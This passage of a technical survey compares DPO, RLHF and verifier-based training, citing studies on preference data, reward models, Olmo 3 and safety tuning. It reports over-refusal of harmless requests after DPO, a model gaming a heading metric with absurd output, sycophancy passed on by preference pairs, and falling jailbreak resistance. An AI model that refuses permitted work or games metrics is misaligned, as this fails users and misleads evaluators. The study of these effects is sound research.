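$$\text{tuned odds} = \text{chosen odds} \times \frac{\text{reference odds}}{\text{rejected odds}}$$

where each term is the odds of a good response. The tuned model beats the chosen set whenever the reference model is better than the rejected set. If the reference model itself wrote the rejected responses, the last factor is one and the tuned model only matches the chosen set. This is the case Pan and colleagues use to argue for a ceiling. In the example, the model would fall from 60% to 50%.

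Even this ceiling depends on $\beta$. If 80% of the chosen responses were good and the reference model wrote the rejected ones, the tuned model would reach 80% at $\beta = 1$ but 91% at $\beta = 0.5$. If only 50% of the chosen responses were good, a lower share than the reference model produces, the tuned model would drop to 40% at $\beta = 0.5$, because the pairs would train it away from its own better responses.

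The ceiling is firmer when the model keeps writing new rejected responses as it trains. The rejected distribution in the formula is then the tuned policy itself, and solving for that policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_w(y \mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this is a blend of 91% the chosen distribution and 9% the reference model. After training, the model in the example would give good responses about 51% of the time. This agrees with the theorem that such training is close to SFT.

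The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it can make the model's better answers dominant but can't add a kind of answer that the model never gives. For a response in neither the chosen nor the rejected set, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is the coverage problem again. The formula also assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent. This holds when two models answer separately, as in Geng's data, but not when a judge picks the better of two samples. If the reference model writes both responses and a perfect judge labels them, good responses win every comparison with bad ones, so the true optimum is 100% good responses at any $\beta$, but the formula gives 93% at $\beta = 1$.

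### Two weak teachers and a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a classifier that labels each input yes or no depending on which side of a flat boundary it falls. Each classifier can be drawn as an arrow at right angles to its boundary. In their setting, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct classifier's arrow. An angle of 36 degrees gives 80% accuracy, and 90 degrees gives 50%, the same as guessing.

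Two such classifiers act as teachers, and a student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's answer to the weaker one's. Where the teachers agree, the two halves of the loss cancel and the student doesn't change. Where they disagree, it does, and on average it moves in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the arrows of the stronger and the weaker teacher. The stronger teacher's arrow points more towards the correct one, so the difference also points partly towards it, however poor both teachers are. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with the correct arrow, and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their unit-length arrows at right angles to it. Training helps if

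$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal. The right side is large only if the teachers' errors line up with the student's. This seldom happens, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student with 80% accuracy.

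The proof guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the three classifiers' errors are all at right angles, the student's accuracy in this example peaks at 80.2% and then falls, because each step also adds some of the teachers' errors. With unlimited training it would fall to 57%, below both teachers. The simplified loss in the proof doesn't prevent this decline because it has no reference model and no weight that shrinks once the student has learned a pair.

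The student does much better, and can reach 87%, if the teachers make the same kind of error, because subtracting one arrow from the other then removes most of that error. This would be a reason to take both responses from one model family, as Geng and colleagues did, although a result for flat boundaries may not hold for language models.

### Learning a difference nobody wanted

The shared weights explain the 81 headings. The ratio formula can't, because answers with more than three headings appear in neither set. The easiest way for a network to make three headings more likely than two is to raise the probability of starting another heading, and this raises it at every point in an answer.

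If the model fits the pairs by adding a fixed amount to an answer's log ratio for each heading, that amount must be 10 to produce a margin of 1 between three headings and two at a beta of 0.1. Each further heading then multiplies the answer's odds by about 22,000, and no pair in the data penalises headings beyond the third. In the experiment, the model turned almost every word into a heading. This scored very well on the measure Geng and colleagues had chosen, but no reader would want such an answer. SFT on answers with nine headings also overshot, though by much less.

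The model extends whatever difference the pairs contain, and a larger model's responses can differ from a smaller model's in more than quality. Geng and colleagues found a possible example in tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering harmful requests. The student's average score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on pairs that prefer the 3B Qwen model's responses to the 1.5B model's. The 3B model resists jailbreaks less well than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 against 71.1, so the pairs may have taught the student to imitate the worse behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, where the larger model is more resistant, and to 79.1 with Tülu 3's own data. Geng and colleagues suspect that the drop is partly due to the prompts, which all these datasets share. Other researchers have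 found that such pairs can pass on sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how easily a superficial feature can stand in for quality when one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the two models' answers that have the feature. A rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when it can't decide, identifies the chosen response with accuracy

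$$\frac12 + \frac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, you can identify the chosen response 75% of the time from bullet points alone. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. On GSM8K problems, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, such as boxed answers and bold text. The classifier ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. In principle, DPO could have fitted the labels for the second pair of models without learning any mathematics.

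### Model size as a label

Labelling by model size may still give the right labels. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of responses from a 3B and a 1.5B model, it preferred the 3B model's response 80.5% of the time. By one estimate, GPT-4 agrees with human labellers only about 65% of the time. A student trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for one trained on labels based on model size.

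If GPT-4o were always right, the size rule would mislabel 19.5% of pairs and lose about 39% of the signal. The two students scored similarly, which suggests either that the large number of pairs made up for this loss or that GPT-4o's labels also contain errors. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote longer answers, by about 200 characters on average on AlpacaEval 2, which fits the known bias of language-model judges toward length.

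### Attempts to repeat the result

Three studies from 2026 tested the idea on other models, with mixed results. The clearest support comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. Their student, Qwen3-8B, was stronger than every model that wrote the training responses. They trained it with DPO on GSM8K questions, using model size to label the response pairs. Training on responses from the best single pair of models raised its average on four reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points. Training a separate small set of added weights for each of three model pairs, then merging the sets, raised the average by 6.8 points.

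The same team had trouble with DPO on tasks that require a model to search for information in several steps. In early tests, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%. The share recovered when they switched to ORPO, a related method with a built-in SFT term. Using SFT alone on responses from the 4B Qwen3 model made the student worse than it was before training.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested NVIDIA's 8B Nemotron reasoning model on mathematics. Preference pairs from a 7B and a 3B model improved it about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 with verified answers, while SFT on the 7B model's responses made it worse. When they used larger models for the chosen responses and kept the 3B model for the rejected ones, mathematics scores hardly changed but science and coding scores rose. This doesn't settle the argument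 between Pan and Geng, because improving the chosen responses also widened the quality gap between the chosen and rejected ones.

Another of Lee's results fits poorly with the idea that the gains come from the gap between chosen and rejected responses. The team built pairs from one model's solutions in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Every combination raised the student's mathematics score from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But wrong solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so training on a preference for them should have lowered the student's score. Some of the gain probably comes from another effect of the training, such as practice with the format.

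Curci and colleagues got much poorer results. They started with the preference data made for a 1B OLMo 2 model, in which a language-model judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, labelled by size. They tried five such pairs. The table shows the change in the average of seven benchmarks, in points.

| Student | Many models with a judge | One pair (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
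|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

For the OLMo 2 model itself, the original data raised scores on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while single pairs lowered them by 0.14 on average. Curci and colleagues attribute the difference to the formatting shortcuts. With single pairs, the students separated chosen from rejected responses far more accurately during training but improved less. For the last column of the table, nine models from different families wrote the responses, and the response from the model with the higher general benchmark scores counted as better. This should make the shortcuts less reliable, because a formatting habit no longer always appears in the chosen response.

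The evidence for that explanation is suggestive but indirect, because nobody removed the formatting differences to see whether the scores recovered. More variety also helped less than the averages imply, because the nine-model data beat the best single pair for only two of the four students. Sun's team likewise found that training on data from several pairs at once did worse than training on data from the best pair alone.

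Curci and colleagues also didn't repeat Geng's experiment exactly. They used different students and pairs, and most of their chosen responses came from models much stronger than the student. Their results show that a single pair of models is often a poor source of preference data. Unlike Geng's and Sun's teams, Curci's team didn't test whether a student can overtake a weaker model that wrote its chosen responses.

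### Why the two studies disagree

Pan and Geng trained the same base model, so that can't explain the main disagreement. The choice of AlpacaEval 2 can't explain it by itself either. On that benchmark, Geng's student reached 36.1% with chosen responses from a model that scores 17.8%, almost the same as the 36.5% Pan's student reached with the best responses available.

The choice of benchmarks may still explain part of the difference between Pan's and Geng's results. With the gap held constant, better chosen responses in Pan's experiment added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 to 3.1 points on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. Geng's plateau is in an average of 11 benchmarks, where an 8-point rise on one benchmark adds only 0.7 points, which is easy to miss on a graph.

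The two studies may also have covered different parts of the same curve. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters until it reaches the student's own level. Many of the original UltraFeedback responses come from older models, so Pan's lower tiers may lie below that level, where both studies' findings imply that improving the chosen responses should help. Similarly, if even Pan's smallest gaps were already on Geng's plateau, widening them would have added little, as Pan found. The two teams measured quality on different scales, so nobody can yet check either suggestion against the published numbers.

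## Does reinforcement learning get more out of the same labels?

Pan's and Geng's teams both trained with DPO, so their results can't separate the limits of the labels from those of DPO. A better test is to train one model with DPO and another with RLHF on the same preference pairs. If both models have the same fault, the data are the likely cause. If the RLHF model does better, the data contain information that DPO didn't use.

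### What a reward model can and cannot add

A reward model can score responses that no labeller has seen. UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs contain at most 122,000 responses, but a reward model trained on them can score millions of new ones, including ones with mistakes the language model makes at its current stage of training.

Reinforcement learning can't add information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) bases this point on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Processing a dataset can lose information about its source but can't create any, and sampling from the language model adds no human judgement. If every chosen answer about medication is both correct and bulleted, the reward model can't distinguish a preference for correctness from a preference for bullets any better than DPO can. Reinforcement learning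 may then produce even more bullets.

Under ideal conditions, as in DPO's derivation, training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning gives the same result as DPO. Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of labels and any coverage if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of rewards, the language model can express the optimal policy, and training finds the exact optimum.

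In practice, methods that use a reward model and fresh samples usually do better. Swamy and colleagues find most support for an explanation based on the generation-verification gap: checking an answer is often easier than producing one. When this is so, a simple reward model is easier to learn from the labels than a complex policy, and reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. They also find evidence against several other explanations, such as a better penalty for moving away from the reference model, but don't rule out that these contribute.

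### How large the difference was in 2024

The most thorough comparison on identical labels, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is now more than two years old. The researchers started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, which averaged 56.8 on their benchmarks before preference training. They ran DPO on 14 datasets, then ran PPO on five of them, training each reward model on the same pairs that DPO had used.

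| Preference data | Average after DPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. Switching from the worst of these datasets to the best raised DPO's result by 6.3 points. Not all of that gain is due to labels, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. A comparison within UltraFeedback comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. Averaging separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, instead of using one overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as PPO's average advantage.

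PPO's largest gains over DPO were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Problems with the Chatbot Arena labels hurt both methods. Training on them cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, a drop about half as large. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers whose votes supplied the labels tended to prefer more toxic replies.

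With PPO, replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback labels raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, although the score on GSM8K's school mathematics rose from 53 to 58. The larger reward model was clearly better at picking good responses, but little of that improvement carried over to the language model trained with PPO. When the researchers instead used each reward model to pick the best of several responses from the SFT model, the gain over the SFT model rose from 5.8 points with the smaller reward model to 10.3 with the larger.

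Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a much larger gap on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Starting from the same Llama-2-7B model, DPO produced safe replies 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. But most of the gap came from a mismatch between the model and the data. DPO's rate rose to 95.8% after extra SFT on the dataset's safe responses and the removal of pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own samples, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%. Both versions remained less helpful than the PPO model.

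On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply to DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO also needed careful tuning, so a badly tuned run could make DPO look like the better algorithm. On a set of introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO lowered the share solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%.

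### How well DPO's implicit reward generalises

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov's team asked how well the method would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* by training an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward on the same pairs, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on new pairs from the same dataset. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

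The difference carried over to the language model's replies. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which gave it a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. They then ran two further rounds on fresh responses to new prompts. The win rate rose to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with labels from DPO's own implicit reward. Both labellers were trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, so the explicit reward model got more out of them.

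The likely reason is how each reward reads a response. An explicit reward model computes its score from a single internal vector that represents the prompt and the whole response:

$$r(x,y) = \langle \mathbf{u},\, \mathbf{h}_{x,y} \rangle$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$ is that vector and $\mathbf{u}$ is a set of learned weights. Two wordings with the same meaning often have similar vectors, so training that raises the score of one tends to raise the other's too. DPO's implicit reward is instead a sum of log ratios for individual tokens. Raising it for "the bill comes to forty pounds" may not raise it for "you owe £40", and can even lower it.

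In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived this difference from the training dynamics and tested it with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward models usually did better than the implicit ones on new pairs from the same dataset and on versions with paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, the implicit rewards did as well or better. So DPO's weakness is mainly with unfamiliar wording, not with every change of subject, although the earlier study did find a disadvantage when the texts to be summarised changed from Reddit posts to news articles.

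The same paper disputes the popular explanation that implicit rewards rank answers badly because the model must also learn to write the good ones. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. A Pythia-1B model trained through its implicit reward never produced a correct route, yet it ranked a correct route above an incorrect one in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly better than an explicit reward model at 98.0%.

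This is mathematically possible because, as with Manacá's refusals, a response can become thousands of times more likely and still be rare. To separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin of $\delta$, the total probability of correct answers needs to grow by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for a margin of 1 at a beta of 0.1. A model can therefore learn everything the labels contain about which answers are correct and still rarely produce one. This counts against the generation-verification gap as the reason for DPO's weaker rankings, but leaves open whether the gap explains why reinforcement learning finds better policies.

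### When each method wins

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method should perform better under which conditions. They measure performance by the true reward minus the KL penalty, and begin with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. In that case, which method does better depends on what each network can express.

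| Reward model can express the true reward | Language model can express the ideal policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either |

Gopalan's example, in which DPO worsened a model with a single adjustable weight, belongs in the second row. Online DPO can't always close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to do so. In the third row, the reward model is too small or too restricted, so it discards information DPO could have used. Shi and colleagues interpret one of DPO's early wins over PPO this way, because PPO's reward model in that experiment started from the small GPT-2 Large.

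The language model usually has the harder job. A reward model needs to score only finished responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time, so each choice must also take account of how the response is likely to continue. The value of an opening $o$ is

$$q(x,o) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, o)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average covers the ways in which the reference model would complete it. Suppose $\beta = 1$, good responses have a reward of 2 and bad ones 0. If the reference model completes opening A well 10% of the time and opening B well 50% of the time, their values are 0.49 and 1.43. The ideal policy therefore multiplies the odds of B over A by 2.6. A reward model needs to know none of this.

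This extra complexity can also make DPO need more labels. Suppose the true reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features in the model's internal vector. For a simplified task with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues prove that the squared error after $n$ comparisons is at most of the order of

$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \ \text{ for a reward model,} \qquad \text{but at least of the order of } \frac{d}{n} \ \text{ for DPO}$$

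when $n$ is large. They cite evidence that a useful reward model can rely on 4% to 8% of its features. With 4,096 features, of which 5% matter, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 2.4 times as many labels. Even this advantage requires a training method that limits how many features the reward model uses, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do. The theorem gives a reason to expect some advantage for RLHF, not a good estimate of its size.

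The team's experiments agree with the theory but are very small. They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and froze some layers to limit what the reward model or the language model could learn. RLHF did better when they restricted the language model, and online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model. In the first case RLHF used the true reward directly, so the result doesn't show how well RLHF would do with a reward learned from labels. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, an explicit reward model became more accurate than DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank.

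### Replacing the label with a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids the limits of preference labels by using different information. A program checks each response, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests, and the reward depends on whether the response passes rather than on someone's preference between two responses.

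Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes each correct solution more likely, with a weight of +0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. RLVR therefore has its own coverage problem, because a model can't learn this way from a problem it never solves.

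A checker can also be wrong. For some of Olmo 3's programming problems, a language model wrote both a solution and the tests. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then discarded the tests the solution had failed. If the solution had a bug, this step could remove the test that exposed it.

A checker helps some algorithms more than others. In their 2024 experiments, Xu and colleagues used programming tests both to reward PPO and to label pairs for iterative DPO, so label errors were rare in both. With the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, SFT solved 3.9% of competition-level problems within five attempts. Iterative DPO lowered this to 3.7%, while PPO raised it to 9.1%. When the model found no correct solution to a problem, DPO used one from the dataset as the chosen response, so part of its training was off-policy. Even so, the results suggest that DPO can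 fail to benefit from nearly perfect labels on hard problems.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 shows what DPO and RLVR each contribute when a developer uses both. Its Think models reason at length before answering, and its Instruct models answer directly. Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 2.3 million examples for SFT, then 200,000 preference pairs for DPO, then about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

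The team labelled the Think pairs by model size alone, but the Instruct pairs took more work. For these, they first used newer models to write the responses and GPT-4.1 to judge them, which gave worse results than the older Olmo 2 data. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, leaving too little contrast. They therefore included responses from weak models in every pool and used the worst response as the rejected one. Combining these pairs with pairs labelled by model size worked better than either kind alone. In the chat data, they also removed pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write longer responses.

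The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter models after each stage. Olmo 3.1 Think is the same Think model after about three times as many reinforcement learning steps. The Instruct model is also from the 3.1 release.

| Benchmark | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | RL, extended (3.1) | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
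| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Across the 16 capability benchmarks used to test both models, DPO raised the Think model's average by about 2 points and the Instruct model's by 11. The first run of reinforcement learning added roughly 1.5 and 6 points more. The two stages improved different things. For the Think model, DPO helped most with chat and coding but slightly weakened its ability to follow exact instructions, which reinforcement learning then improved greatly. Reinforcement learning also undid some of DPO's gains in open chat, even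 though a judge model rewarded good chat responses throughout. By the end of the extended run, the Think model's AlpacaEval 2 score had fallen back to its post-SFT level.

DPO also improved a model that further imitation made worse. On an early 7-billion-parameter Think model, further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same chosen responses, with responses from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the chosen responses were worse than the data the model had already imitated, so only the contrast with weaker responses still helped. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, was nevertheless stronger than the student, averaging 83.2 on the same benchmarks.

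When the team gave each model up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO version solved more problems than the SFT version. So besides making the model more consistent, DPO enabled it to solve some problems that the SFT version rarely or never solved. This also gives reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reward.

The closest thing to a direct contest is a test on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

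| Training | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 |

DPO alone did slightly better than reinforcement learning alone, and the two together did best. By the team's own noise measurements, repeating the tests would change such an average by only about 0.2 points, but each average comes from one training run, and another run could change it by more. The two methods also used different labels. DPO learned from the difference between a large and a small model, while reinforcement learning used other prompts, programs that check answers and a judge model. The result shows that these two sources of information complement each other, but not which algorithm would make better use of the same source.

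Reinforcement learning also takes far more compute, because the model must keep generating new responses. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the team used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting.

Other developers combine the stages differently. Ettinger and colleagues note that SmolLM3 used SFT and DPO without reinforcement learning, and that two other open reasoning projects, OpenThoughts3 and S1, used only SFT. The 2026 uses of DPO mentioned earlier, in *WildTrace*, Yuan's study and the Manacá project, all involve open or fairly small models, so they are weak evidence of how the largest companies now use DPO.

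## Does preference tuning make refusals rigid and weaken situational judgement?

Developers also use DPO to teach models which requests to decline. A model that learns this badly may decline harmless requests (over-refusal) or give the same worded refusal whatever the request (a refusal template). It may also lose some situational judgement, the ability to fit a response to the person, purpose and circumstances of a request rather than to its surface wording. DPO can clearly increase over-refusal when the safety data are one-sided. The evidence that it causes refusal templates is weaker, because SFT and the data can produce them too. Only one of the studies below comes close to measuring situational judgement directly.

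### How one-sided pairs teach a shortcut

A typical safety pair has a harmful request, a chosen response that refuses and a rejected response that complies. If every pair has this form, a model can distinguish the two responses by their first few words, such as "I'm sorry" and "Step 1". The label records only that the refusal was preferred, so the model doesn't have to learn what makes the request harmful. A rule such as "refuse anything that mentions poison" may fit the data as well as a rule about what the user intends.

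Consider the question "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" Nearly everyone who asks it wants to avoid an accident, but it shares much of its vocabulary with requests for a way to make toxic gas. Let $z(x)$ be the log-odds that a model opens its reply to request $x$ with a refusal rather than an answer, and let $h(x)$ be the vector that represents the request inside the model. To keep things simple, suppose training changes only the vectors for these two openings. One small step on a harmful request $x_i$ then changes the log-odds for any other request $x'$ by

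$$\Delta z(x') \approx 2\,\eta\,\beta\, s\,\big\langle h(x'),\, h(x_i)\big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $s$ is the weight from the DPO gradient. The more a request resembles the harmful ones inside the model, the more likely a refusal becomes.

Each request can be described by three numbers. The first is always 1, the second is 1 if the request mentions danger, and the third is 1 if the user wants to do harm. The harmful requests in the data are (1, 1, 1), the cleaning question is (1, 1, 0), and a request for a soup recipe is (1, 0, 0). Their inner products with a harmful request are 3, 2 and 1. The cleaning question therefore gets two-thirds as much push towards refusal as a harmful request, even though it is not in the data.

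Pairs in which an answer beats a refusal train the model to refuse less. The table shows how often the model refuses each request if these pairs and pairs in which the refusal wins are equally common and equally weighted, and training continues until the model refuses 99.8% of harmful requests.

| Pairs used in training | Harmful request | Cleaning question | Soup recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% | 0.1% |
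| Harmful requests only | 99.8% | 53% | 0.7% |
| Harmful requests and recipes | 99.8% | 29% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests and harmless ones that mention danger | 99.8% | 2% | 0.1% |

Recipe examples cancel the general shift towards refusing but leave the extra tendency to refuse requests that mention danger. Only harmless requests that look dangerous cancel both. These percentages are only an illustration, because a real model has thousands of dimensions and training also changes how it represents requests. But they suggest that harmless examples should help most when they resemble the harmful ones.

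Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tested whether refusals depend on reasoning. They trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, in several chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In every layer, the classifiers separated safe from unsafe text almost perfectly. They were much worse at separating true from false answers to reasoning problems, with accuracy near 50% in the first 11 layers and just over 60% in later ones. The researchers then switched off the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers that did best on reasoning. Accuracy on reasoning fell to about 50% throughout, while accuracy on safety stayed close to 100%.

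This fits the shortcut explanation without proving it. Openly harmful text is easy to recognise, so even a model that does reason about difficult cases may still recognise it after damage that ruins its performance on harder tasks. A better test would use requests like the cleaning question. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, since Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 with RLHF.

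### Over-refusal after DPO

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, measured over-refusal after each stage of training. Copies of a language model discussed how a set of safety policies applied to each request and corrected one another's reasoning, then another copy edited the result. The researchers used SFT to train Mistral-7B on this reasoning and the final responses, with about equal numbers of harmful and ordinary prompts. For DPO, they used 3,000 more prompts from the same collection as the harmful ones.

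The table gives the share of harmless requests the model answered in XSTest, a set of questions that contain alarming words, such as one asking how to kill a Python program. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts from real users that received a safe reply.

| Training | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 31.0% |
| SFT on safe responses without reasoning | 87.6% | 33.5% |
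| SFT with deliberated reasoning | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 80.7% | 94.2% |

SFT raised the over-refusal rate from 1.2% to 8.2%, and DPO then raised it to 19.3%, so DPO accounts for about 11 of the roughly 18 points. The ordinary prompts in the SFT data were general instructions, which in the example above would only partly keep the model from refusing a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

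The choice of pairs mattered even more than the choice between SFT and DPO. In one version, Kumarage and colleagues followed the common practice of sampling both responses from the SFT model, and used a harmful-text classifier to judge them. The SFT model's reasoning was already mostly sound, so the chosen and rejected responses followed the policies about equally well. After DPO on these pairs, up to 100% of replies to harmful prompts were safe, but the share of harmless requests answered fell as low as 51.8%. Because the paired responses differed so little in safety, the labels may mostly have rewarded extra caution.

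The DPO result in the table comes from pairs with a clearer contrast. To get a rejected response, the researchers put a misleading belief in front of the prompt, which led the model to reason its way into breaking a policy. The clearer contrast limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

Razin's team also trained on pairs of similar safe responses, and their models refused harmful requests less often. So pairs that are too similar can make models refuse more or less often, perhaps depending on what the judge rewards, though nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

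A study of Hausa, a major West African language, seems to show DPO reducing over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on translated safety data, first with SFT and then with DPO. One version used 3,000 human-corrected examples, and another added 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. Google's Gemini judged the replies to 200 harmless and 500 harmful prompts.

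| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

False refusals fell sharply after DPO, and Gemini rated 94% to 95% of the replies to harmful prompts as low quality. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model to refuse fluently and DPO taught it when to refuse.

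A simpler reading of the table is that DPO returned the model almost exactly to its original behaviour. Examples in the paper support this reading. Both the original model and the DPO models rambled about the shop without refusing when asked how to steal candles from it, and answered in Chinese when asked about a Hausa food. Gemini counted incoherent replies to harmful prompts as safe, so every model, including the untrained one, had a refusal rate of 100%. The similarity between the original and DPO models would be expected if DPO had started from the original model, although the paper says it started from the SFT versions.

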